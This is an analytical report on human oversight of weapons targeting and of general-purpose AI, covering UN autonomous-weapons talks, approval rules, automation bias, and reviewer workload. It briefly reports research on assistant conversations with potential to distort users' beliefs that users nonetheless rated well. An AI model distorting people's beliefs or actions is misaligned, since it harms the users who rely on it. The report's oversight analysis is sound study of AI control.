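# Human oversight of weapons targeting and of general-purpose AI: where the comparison fails and what carries over

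## How weapons targeting is overseen, and why it is compared with general-purpose AI

Weapons targeting is the process by which an armed force chooses what to attack, works out how to attack it and checks the result. Human oversight of targeting consists of the decisions and checks that people still make in that process, and their power to stop it. Diplomats, soldiers and campaigners have argued about this oversight since the early 2010s, as software has taken over more of the work of finding and choosing targets. General-purpose AI is newer, and the term refers to models, such as those behind chatbots and software agents, that can do many tasks their makers did not fix in advance. It is compared with weapons targeting because the people who write rules for it must also decide what a person must still do when a machine does most of the work, and militaries have dealt with that problem for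 longer.

People in both fields now use the terms human control, human judgement and human in the loop. But an officer who approves an air strike has a very different job from an office worker who lets a software agent answer email, and a rule that helps the officer may do nothing for the office worker. To tell whether it would help, one has to know why it works in targeting.

### One deliberate strike

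Armed forces separate deliberate targeting, which they plan in advance, from dynamic targeting, where the target turns up during an operation. A hypothetical example of deliberate targeting is a planned attack on an enemy army's warehouse of artillery shells on the edge of a town. Forces name and divide the steps of targeting differently, but the order is much the same everywhere.

Targeting begins with an objective, before any target is chosen. The commander decides what the force should achieve, such as leaving the enemy's guns in one sector short of shells within a week, and what it must avoid, such as cutting the road civilians use to leave. Later steps refer back to this decision because a strike that does not serve the objective has little military advantage to weigh against the harm it does.

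Analysts then look for things whose loss would have that effect. They find the warehouse in satellite images, watch lorries come and go, and compare what they see with intercepted messages. A person has to decide whether the building is what it seems to be and whether it counts as a military objective, meaning that it contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage. Other staff check it against lists of protected places, such as hospitals, and may remove it from the target list.

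Planners choose the weapon and how and when to use it. They estimate how many civilians a strike would probably kill or injure, then repeat the estimate for a smaller bomb, a different angle, or a strike at three in the morning instead of noon. Much of this is calculation, but someone still decides whether the estimate is good enough to rely on.

A legal adviser reviews the file under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The adviser checks whether the target is lawful (distinction), whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage (proportionality), and whether the planners have taken all feasible steps to reduce that harm (precautions). The adviser makes a recommendation, but the commander decides whether to approve the attack, reject it or postpone the decision. If the expected harm is above what this commander may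 accept alone, the file goes to someone more senior.

After an attack is approved, the crew that carries it out still confirms that it has the right building, looks for people who were not there the day before, and calls the attack off if the facts have changed. An approval can become outdated before the attack takes place, a point Norway's delegates made at talks in Geneva in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session. They read the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, as calling for reassessment as circumstances change.

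In the last step, damage assessment, analysts ask whether the warehouse burned, whether the shells stopped arriving, and who was hurt. A commander then decides whether to strike again or open an inquiry.

For a target that appears without warning, forces compress all this into a cycle of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, published an illustrative case in which a commander has ninety seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an AI system, and the legal officer has thirty of those seconds to advise. But a partner force's intelligence cell, whose members the commander has never met, has already spent sixteen hours piecing together the target's movements. So "the human decision" to strike is several decisions by different people, most of whom leave the next person something to check.

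### What the machine does, and where the person stands

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Governments have been working on a fuller description through the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty forum in Geneva. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from December of that year, describes such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The description still covers a weapon if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand.

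That last clause matters because somebody nearly always sets parameters. A user might send a munition to circle over an area and dive on any radar that switches on. The user has chosen a kind of target, a place and a period, but not the specific radar or the moment of the strike. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, traces the legal and ethical difficulties to the user not choosing, or even knowing, the specific target. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a special role in the law of war, has the same emphasis.

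The diplomats took until the last evening to settle which systems the group's description covers. In the United Nations transcript of the group's closing session in September 2026, the chair distinguishes between a particular enemy formation that personnel have selected themselves and a category of targets within which the system makes the selection. The description covers a system that selects targets within a category, and the test is what the system can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

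A decision-support system suggests targets or courses of action to a person, who formally decides. The Israeli military has described Lavender, a system it used in Gaza, in these terms. As The Cove recounts, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in 2024 that officers relied on AI-derived target lists at large scale. The military rejected the reporting and said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence that aided human analysis but did not replace it. The legal category is fairly clear, but in practice the person's control depends on how carefully they check the suggestions. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias, and an officer who approves every suggestion has only formal control. Diplomats considered this case in 2024, when an earlier UN draft extended the description of autonomous weapons to those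 that need "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36 supported the extension as a guard against loopholes.

General-purpose AI does not belong on this scale of weapon autonomy, which measures how much of one task, attacking, the machine performs. The same general-purpose model can summarise a lease, write a program or sort intelligence reports. If someone builds it into a decision-support system, it is both general-purpose AI and decision support. Responsibility for it is also divided differently, among the provider that makes the model available, the deployer (such as a hospital or a bank) that puts it to work, and the user who operates it.

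The "loop" terms describe a person's role while a system runs. A human in the loop takes part in a particular decision, usually by approving it, as when an officer approves a warehouse from a machine's list of targets. A human on the loop watches the system act and can stop it, like the operator of an air-defence battery that fires by itself at incoming missiles. When the human is out of the loop, nobody is in a position to intervene once the system is running. A software agent can work in all three ways. It can ask permission before each command (per-action approval), run while its user watches, or run unattended overnight.

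None of these phrases measures how good the oversight is. In the September talks, Singapore's delegates argued that air defence threats arrive within seconds and that a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully in that time. An organisation chart would still show the operator as on the loop.

### Three wordings for the human part

Diplomats have disagreed for more than a decade about what to call the person's role. The first term was "meaningful human control", which Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, traces to a 2013 report by Article 36. The report set three requirements. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why an object was suggested as a target, the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess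 the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Campaigners back the phrase mainly because of the accountability part. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control. Panama's delegates similarly argued in September that without human control, it is hard to determine who answers for a war crime. The Cove counts 42 states behind the phrase in a joint statement of September 2025, but that may overstate their attachment to the exact words. *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025), a joint paper that appears to come from the same group, notes a "growing convergence" around the different phrase in the UN draft.

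Trabucco doubts that the 2013 definition adds much. Commanders already have a legal duty to gather the information it requires. Requiring a positive action does secure control, but it gives up the speed that made autonomous weapons attractive. Accountability comes after the attack, so it doesn't change how the weapon behaves. Trabucco would also look for control earlier, in the weapon's design and in the decision about where to send it. This is a fair criticism of a definition built around the moment of attack, but the point about accountability is weaker, since people who expect to answer for an outcome may take more care beforehand.

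The key phrase in US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" lets the amount of supervision vary with the weapon and its use. Judgment can be complete before a weapon is launched, whereas control seems to have to continue afterward. NATO's principles use similar wording, "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Britain's current military AI policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", while the wider framework around it refers to meaningful human control.

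Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, describes the American delegation rejecting the words "human control" at the March 2026 session and offering "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected that this was too weak to protect civilians. Varella, who coordinates a disarmament programme, links the refusal to the American military's use of AI in targeting. The United States itself says that existing law suffices, a position it shares with Russia, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

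The UN draft of December 2025 had "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which reads like a compromise, with a noun from each camp and an adjective that leaves the amount open. The drafters attached measures to it:

- a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
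- no significant change to the mission's parameters by the system itself, including through learning on the job;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it disables itself;
- operation inside a defined perimeter, against military objects.

By the end of the March session, more than 70 states wanted to open negotiations on the basis of this draft, by Varella's count. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats the measures as practical guidance and says governments must not lose the detail in them. In the September talks, the ICRC's delegates explained that, as they understood "control," the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons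 systems* (2026) treats what this control is called as less important than how it is described, and calls for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack it.

In the last week of talks, the chair changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", and delegates treated the change as substantive. Israel welcomed it because the original phrase, taken as one concept, could be read as requiring people to supervise a weapon continuously. Britain noted that armed forces rely on many controls besides those a human exerts directly. Pakistan objected that if only the judgement is expressly human, readers may conclude that a machine could control itself. Norway was willing to accept the new order but rejected the suggestion that a determination made before activation is always enough. It said people must also be able to act on a later judgement if the law requires one.

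The group adopted its report, which included a requirement of control and human judgement, by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told delegates at a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). Türkiye had already stated on record that it read the wording as creating no new legal standard and no duty of constant control. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the treaty's review conference failed in November to launch negotiations on legal rules.

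The dispute over terminology reflects a practical disagreement about whether a person's role can end when the machine starts. The same question applies to a software agent working through the night, but the delegates assume a mission with an area, a duration and a list of target types, so their answers may not apply.

### How the language reached civilian policy

Engineers used the phrase "human in the loop" before arms-control lawyers did, so not every civilian use of it comes from the military. But civilian and military discussions of oversight do borrow from each other. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the September talks whose organisers compared the European Union's AI Act with South Korea's framework law on AI, to see how "human judgment and control" might work in practice and what that implied for weapons. Companies also use this language in contracts.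 According to Varella, Anthropic's terms of use exclude fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, and the reported text of OpenAI's agreement with the American military refers to cases where law or policy "requires human control".

Heads of government have also called for human control, both of military AI and of AI in general. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, also quotes Bessent as saying that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". (SI, for superintelligence, is the administration's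 preferred term for advanced AI.) In the broader Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Xi had pressed for safeguards in similar words at the White House two months earlier, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

These are different commitments. Bessent's version concerns an identifiable kind of decision that a particular person would ordinarily make, though the word "major" leaves smaller actions open. The Chinese version covers chatbots as much as missile batteries and doesn't specify which human should control what. A reader who treats the two as the same moves from targeting to all of general-purpose AI without noticing.

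*AI is Like…*, by Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies used for AI and groups them by what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for and what it does to society. They include "weapon", "brain", "tool", "advisor", "companion", "judge" and "the new electricity". According to Maas, such analogies influence what inventors build, which scholars study the results and how, what reaches the regulatory agenda, how policymakers frame the options, and how legislatures and courts respond.

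The American military's early talk of "cyberspace" made the internet a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, in The Regulatory Review, relays Maas's argument that this helped to justify a Cyber Command. If AI is called a "product", product-safety law seems the natural law to apply, and harms to fundamental rights that do not resemble consumer injuries are overlooked. In American law, a chatbot's maker is probably immune from liability for what it produces if courts liken the chatbot to a search engine, but not if they liken it to a content provider.

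An analogy influences a choice, but other factors mostly determine it. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which participants read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read the "beast" version were more inclined towards policing and punishment, but most of those who read the "virus" version also favoured these remedies. The weapon analogy probably pushes regulators towards having a person approve each act, because that is the form of oversight it suggests.

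Maas also explains why a loose phrase can be so popular. He uses a term from legal theory, "incompletely theorized agreement", for cases where parties accept the same broad words for different reasons. "Human control" suits that purpose very well, but it is much less useful to an engineer who has to decide when a program should pause for human input.

### When the comparison fails

Maas holds that an analogy cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. Philosophers of science have worked out in more detail what makes an analogy suitable. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), Mary Hesse discussed the comparison of gas molecules with billiard balls. The properties they share, such as moving and colliding, are the positive analogy, and those they don't share, such as the balls' colour, are the negative analogy. The difference in colour doesn't weaken the comparison,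 because colour plays no part in explaining how the balls bounce. The neutral analogy consists of properties that nobody has yet sorted into either group, and it is the valuable part because new predictions come from it.

Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) turned this into a stricter requirement. Anyone arguing from an analogy must first explain how the known features produce the result of interest in the familiar case. They must then look for critical differences, which are features that help produce the result in the familiar case but are missing from the new one. Other differences matter little, even if there are many of them.

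In this report, the analogy between weapons targeting and general-purpose AI fails for an oversight practice when a difference between the two removes a supporting condition, meaning a feature of the setting that the practice needs to work. Differences that leave these conditions in place do not make the analogy fail. If someone could supply the missing condition by other means, the practice needs rebuilding. If nobody can, and the practice would still look like oversight to outsiders, it is misleading.

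The Cove proposes a "second pair of eyes" rule, under which a second person must approve AI-recommended strikes above a set threshold, such as a given probability of civilian harm. A unit's procedures would set the threshold, the second approver's rank and role, the longest delay allowed and the record to keep. If each reviewer misses one bad recommendation in ten, two who judge independently would both miss only one in a hundred. But if the second reads the same screen and tends to go along with the first, and so misses half of what the first missed, both would miss one in twenty.

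The practice needs a separate decision that can wait, a threshold that keeps the number of cases small, and a second person who is competent, independent and free to refuse. These conditions can also be met outside war. For example, a bank whose software agent prepares payments can meet them for transfers above a set amount. Someone at home who asks an agent to tidy a folder of files has no threshold and no second person, and clicking "approve" twice would not supply either. Because both uses may run on the same model, whether the conditions are met has to be judged for each use rather than for general-purpose AI as a whole.

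The higher stakes of killing do not rule out such borrowing from targeting to office work, but they do affect how much delay is acceptable. To prevent a wrongful death, a force will accept a delay that nobody would accept to prevent a badly sorted folder. A harder problem is that the test assumes the practice already works in targeting. The Cove offers its rule as a draft for units to try, with no record of results, and argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for commanders who act on AI recommendations.

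## Single strike decisions and continuous everyday use

The officer who approves the strike on the warehouse has a hard job, but four features of a strike make it possible. The attack has a start and an end. The weapon has a defined task, and engineers have tested it on that task. The result is grave and irreversible, so people accept delay beforehand. And when unsure, the officer can default to not firing, which is usually safer for the people who might be hit. Using a chatbot to draft letters, get advice, learn algebra or write code has these features only some of the time.

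### A start, an end and a known task

A strike file describes one event. The reviewer can ask what will happen between the weapon's release and its impact, and analysts can later compare the answer with what happened. This kind of review is possible even for a weapon that searches for its own target, as long as somebody has limited where and how long it searches.

Drafting is the everyday use of a model most like a single strike decision, because the author can read a letter before sending it, and sending it finishes the task. Advice has no such end point, since someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister on Monday may come back on Thursday with the sister's reply. If the system has a memory, Monday's conversation affects Thursday's answer. Tutoring is meant to improve what the pupil can do alone in June, and no single explanation in March determines that. A programmer can review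 a code change before adding it to a product, but the change may then run for years alongside code that nobody had written at the time of the review.

The task is a separate matter. A missile built to home in on radars has a job narrow enough to test, and states that have joined Additional Protocol I must check whether a new weapon is lawful. An officer can rely on that work and doesn't have to find out in the middle of an operation whether the missile can recognise a radar. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, an essay on who controls such weapons and when, warns that no test programme can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts, but the testers at least know what they are testing for. The provider of a general-purpose model can test a sample of uses, and then its customers think of others. (The European Union's AI Act relies on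 a comparable idea, a system's "intended purpose".)

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that nobody should criticise or regulate "AI" as such. They borrow the defence analyst Paul Scharre's comparison of AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which have many applications, rather than to a discrete technology such as railroads. Their evidence is a survey of military systems. A facial-recognition system raises worries about bias based on people's appearance. Software that translates and summarises intercepted speech raises few such worries, but it may misread a harmless local expression as a threat. They see little to fear from GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching the US Defense Department's own policy documents, because its job is so narrow. They are much more worried about Ask Sage, a platform that helps government staff with coding, purchasing, compliance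 and data analysis.

They advise naming the particular system, which is enough for most of their examples. It isn't enough for general-purpose AI, because one model has many uses and a regulator has to name the use as well. A deployer can also narrow a model to a single use, as GAMECHANGER's makers did, and then test it for that use, much as engineers test a missile. So somebody can supply the missing condition, but only by giving up some of the generality that people pay for.

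### When refusing also does harm

The gravity of a strike helps the people who oversee it. Because a death is final, an armed force will assign analysts and lawyers to the decision and accept delay. Everything on a target list is grave, so nobody has to search it for the serious cases. Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, a paper from a research internship, argues that higher risk calls for more control in civilian and military AI alike, which seems right. But with a chatbot, it is hard to tell which questions carry the risk. Of a thousand questions about headaches, nearly all may be trivial while one comes from somebody having a stroke, and that question may read just like the others.

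Not firing is a less reliable default, because it does not protect a crew under missile attack or the town behind them. But it usually spares the people the weapon is aimed at, so it is a sensible fallback for a reviewer in doubt about the warehouse.

Medicine has no equivalent rule. When a hospital uses a model to pick out brain scans that need urgent attention, a doctor who ignores a doubtful warning may leave a bleed untreated, while a doctor who acts on it may send a healthy patient for a risky procedure. In a benefits office, an official who sets a doubtful claim aside may leave a family without money for rent. If nothing happens until a person approves, checking each case delays help for the people waiting.

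Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a week, nearly all of them valid, and uses a model that would wrongly grant 20. If staff check every claim first, they prevent at most 20 overpayments but make 1,000 households wait, say, three weeks longer. The office could instead pay at once and look for errors afterwards, because it can recover an overpayment or write it off, whereas a commander cannot undo a strike.

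Wrongful refusals are harder to repair. The claimant may not know about the error, or may lose a flat before winning the appeal. Appeal can replace prior approval only if people learn of the decision, can reach someone who can change it, and get an answer before the damage becomes permanent. In a benefits office, this suggests letting the system grant claims by itself and having a person examine the ones it would refuse. A targeting staff would recognise this reasoning, which assigns human review to the outcome that is harder to undo.

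### Harms with no moment of decision

An appeal needs an error that somebody can point to, and some harms happen without one. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule, so a reviewer would approve every one. Over many sessions, though, the replies keep confirming the same account, and other explanations become harder to consider. The paper presents this as a risk to investigate and does not assume that repeated use is harmful. It cites studies of AI companions that found short-term reductions in loneliness.

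The evidence for slow dependence is better, but it covers only the first step. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first trial, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, and one group had a chatbot, GPT-5, in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given the chatbot the solutions, so a participant could simply type "answer?". They then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the chatbot solved 57%, against 74% in the group that never had it. They also skipped more problems (20% against 11%), even though wrong answers carried no penalty.

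That comparison was flawed because the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the chatbot could help weak participants reach three. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 667 people and a test beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers did worse (65%) than those who said they had asked for hints (76%), but participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. These results show a modest loss after about 15 minutes of help with fractions, but not the effect of a year of help.

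*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) covers a longer period but relies on softer evidence: what staff said as an AI system entered their work planning medical treatment. At first, faster planning meant more patients treated and slightly better plans, which hid any loss of expertise. About six months in, participants' worries became more concrete, and some described skills fading from disuse, though others took steps to stay in practice. No approval step would have caught the fading skills, because the individual plans were good.

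Losing a skill is not always harmful. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They looked for something more serious, the potential for a conversation to distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort beliefs, which was the most common severe type. They could see only single transcripts, so they could not follow anyone over months.

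Their most awkward finding for human oversight is that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. In everyday use, the person who approves an answer is usually the person who asked for it, and people like some of the worst answers. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", although they had approved the messages when they sent them.

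Small errors get past an approver for a simpler reason, which is that one person sees them too rarely to notice a pattern. Suppose a model drafts letters to tenants and understates the notice period in one letter out of 200. A housing officer who signs 20 letters a week will meet the error about once every ten weeks, will correct it if the week is quiet, and will have no reason to connect it with the last one. A million letters would contain 5,000 such errors, all in the landlords' favour. An auditor who checked a few thousand letters at random would probably see the pattern within days.

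General-purpose AI can also give similar advice to millions of people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) points out that audits of AI-written software check whether a recommendation is correct, secure, maintainable and legal for the person who receives it, but not what happens when many people adopt the same acceptable recommendation. If a model recommends the same good software library to everyone, a flaw later found in that library will affect all their products at once. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that relying on common algorithmic advice can benefit each user and still reduce overall welfare. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites this result in its study of how shared models make people's writing more alike.

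Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and Raghavan is now among the less worried. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider cases where one algorithm makes all the decisions of a certain type, such as hiring or lending. Critics fear that the same people will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a single algorithm raises this risk, and they conclude that the remaining objections, though some have force, are not decisive in general. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* also found that the outcome depends on context. AI can standardise programmers' technical conventions while their strategies stay varied.

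Whether giving many people the same advice causes harm probably depends on whether other people's choices change the value of that advice. The correct dose of paracetamol is still good advice when a million patients hear it, but telling a million savers to withdraw their money from the same bank this afternoon may bring the bank down, even if the advice was prudent for each of them. A person approving one answer cannot tell how many others are receiving it, so somebody has to compare many outputs at once or follow people over time to find such harms.

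### The moral case for a person who can decline

Most arguments for keeping a person in targeting are about results, such as that people catch errors or take more care because they may have to answer for what happens. These arguments weaken as machines improve. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) look for one that doesn't. They assume, for the sake of argument, that an autonomous weapon obeys the law of war at least as well as soldiers do.

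They begin with the fact that that law permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, so a soldier with an enemy in the sights may always decide not to shoot. Their example comes from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, which retells a story of George Orwell's from the Spanish Civil War. A half-dressed man ran along the top of an enemy trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature, so he did not fire, although it would have been legal.

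A soldier can choose to spare a lawful target, but an autonomous weapon that attacks everything it lawfully may attack removes that choice. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that soldiers then lose part of their human agency, and the person targeted loses the hope that somebody might relent. War also changes, because armed forces that used only some of the force the law permits could now use all of it, all the time. Shany and Shereshevsky want to preserve the ability to choose otherwise, even on a whim. Their argument does not depend on compassion, since soldiers also bring anger and cruelty to the battlefield.

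They concede that the argument could be overridden if autonomous weapons dramatically outperformed people and considerably reduced suffering. They also concede that it would lose some of its strength if engineers built weapons that sometimes held back as people do, although that restraint would itself be programmed.

An obvious objection is that the commander who launches the weapon does choose, and could have left it on the ground. Shany and Shereshevsky answer this partly by definition, since they count as control only a person's ability to intervene during the engagement. A better answer, from their own example, is that the commander who approves a category of targets never sees the man with the trousers, and mercy like Orwell's needs a particular person to look at. The first concession is more damaging than this objection, because they don't say how many lives a weapon would have to save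 before the freedom to relent gives way, which is the main question for the civilians concerned.

The argument partly applies outside war, wherever a rule permits a hardship without requiring it. A benefits agency may be allowed to cut a payment when a claimant misses an appointment, and a clerk may decide not to because the claimant's mother has just died. A system that imposes every permitted cut leaves no room for that decision. But unlike someone killed in a strike, the claimant can still ask somebody else for mercy the following week. Where the law obliges the agency to pay, a clerk who decides on a whim only treats claimants unequally. And when a model summarises a lease or corrects a spreadsheet, there is often nobody a person could decide to spare.

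Even where the argument applies, it requires little of the human. Shany and Shereshevsky say that it does not carry over directly to decision-support systems, because a soldier who defers to the machine still has the formal capacity to refuse. By that standard, a clerk who approves every recommendation without reading it would meet the requirement. Their argument can therefore support a right to reach a human being with discretion, but a demand that the human check carefully has to be justified by results.

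### What people in nine countries object to

Public opinion gives some idea of how far people extend their unease about killing machines. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries (the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). They registered their hypotheses in advance. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses varied in two ways, by whether they involved lethal force and by how much the system did without a person:

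| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-lethal** | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| **Lethal** | Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | Suggesting attack options during combat | A defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

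In every country, average support was higher for the three non-lethal uses than for the three lethal ones. Support also fell as automation rose, and the drop from a human in the loop to full autonomy was larger for lethal uses. The autonomous defence system had the lowest average support in every country, but that average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

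Jungherr and his co-authors also found that, across all six uses together, support was almost unrelated to objecting on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions (a standardised coefficient of −0.02), but strongly related to believing that AI benefits society (0.63). When they looked at the autonomous defence system alone, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, the objection went with lower support (−0.17), though the belief in benefits was still more strongly related to support (0.74). To their surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they expected rival states to adopt it.

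One weakness of the survey is that its six uses differ in more than lethality and automation. Evacuation routes, unlike attack options, save people. Another, as the researchers point out, is that the least popular item describes a defensive system, so a weapon that searched for people to attack might have been even less popular. But the pattern fits the limits of the moral argument fairly well, because people who object to machines killing on their own generally did not object to machines reading satellite images. The survey included no civilian uses, so it can't show what people want from AI in tutoring or a benefits office. It does suggest that campaigners cannot cite public dislike of killer robots as support for a rule that a person must approve ordinary AI outputs.

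### Where the contrast weakens

An intelligence officer could fairly reply that no real strike is as tidy as the warehouse strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condenses several countries' doctrines into four phases, from setting goals to assessing the result. The phases overlap and loop back. An autonomous weapon works only in the third phase, when the force carries out the mission, but a decision-support system can be useful in all four. The attack happens in the third phase, but the decision to attack may have begun well before.

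As Wood and colleagues describe it, largely from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, the Israeli database Lavender combines signs such as messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score for each person, then ranks people by score. With any system of this kind, somebody has to choose the data and the score at which a name goes on the list. If a force lowered its cut-off so that the list grew from 1,000 names to 4,000, that one change would expose 3,000 more people to attack. It might not appear in any of their strike files, where the reviewing officer sees a name that is already on the list.

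Blanchard and Bruun distinguish between how autonomous weapons and support systems cause harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it. If a support system makes the same mistake, a person must believe it and act on it before the civilian is harmed. This is a safeguard in principle, but they warn that speed and automation bias can weaken it until the operator passively approves whatever appears, and the support system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon. Sometimes changing a setting is enough to remove the human decision. In manual mode, the crew of an American Patriot air-defence battery decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, but in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it without them.

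This reply is partly right. Modern targeting causes diffuse harms of its own, and a badly chosen cut-off does damage in much the same way as a model's small errors in tenants' letters. But a strike, unlike a tutor's advice, still ends in a particular attack on a particular target at a known time. People therefore have a last chance to stop it, and investigators can later work back from the result to the cut-off.

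The reply also changes which parts of weapons oversight are worth borrowing for civilian AI. Just Security's essay divides control of a weapon among designers, commanders and operators, and concludes that operators have the least control in some ways. A civilian rule that copies only the final approval therefore copies the step that depends most on other people's work.

Software agents make civilian AI use more like a strike decision because they carry out specific acts, such as paying an invoice instead of only explaining how to pay it. Each act has identifiable details, such as a payment's amount, recipient and time, the file to be deleted, or a message's addressee. Ordinary software can therefore recognise and pause these acts without analysing the conversation that led to them. Withholding the act is also more or less a safe default, as it is with a strike. Delaying a payment to an unknown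 account rarely hurts anyone, though a late rent payment might.

Engineers can also make an AI's actions reversible, which no weapons crew can do for a strike after release. They can hold a new payment for a day, move deleted files to a folder from which the user can restore them, or delay outgoing mail for a minute. A person then needs to approve only the actions that are still irreversible, which keeps the number of requests down.

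But much of an agent's work remains continuous. An agent that repairs a program may run 300 commands, each harmless, and leave the owner with software that nobody in the company understands. Even the discrete acts depend on what came before. The person who approves the payment sees a name and an amount. To judge whether the invoice was genuine, they would need to know what the agent read an hour earlier and what it left out of its summary. They are about as poorly informed on that as an officer looking at a name on a list.

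## How much time a reviewer has for each decision

An approver who knows too little can often find out more, but only if there is time, and that depends on how many other decisions are waiting. If N decisions arrive each day and a reviewer spends t seconds on each one, then

reviewers needed = N × t / 28,800

where 28,800 is the number of seconds in an eight-hour shift. This is a low estimate, because it assumes that nobody takes a break, asks a colleague or goes back to an earlier case.

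### A thousand targets and 2.5 billion messages

Suppose a campaign attacks 1,000 targets a day. At 20 seconds per target, one person could approve the whole list in under six hours. With eight-hour shifts, ten minutes per target would take 21 reviewers, and an hour per target would take 125. If each target needed sixteen hours of one person's work, the time the intelligence cell spent on its target in The Cove's illustrative case, the force would need 2,000 people.

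Armed forces have run staffs of that size. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the American cell for urgent targets in the Iraq war needed more than 2,000 support staff. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps later achieved comparable performance with twenty people and the Maven Smart System, software that combines image recognition with other data to identify targets. Twenty people with 1,000 targets a day would have just under ten minutes for each. A rich military can therefore largely choose how long reviews last by setting its staffing and the pace of its operations.

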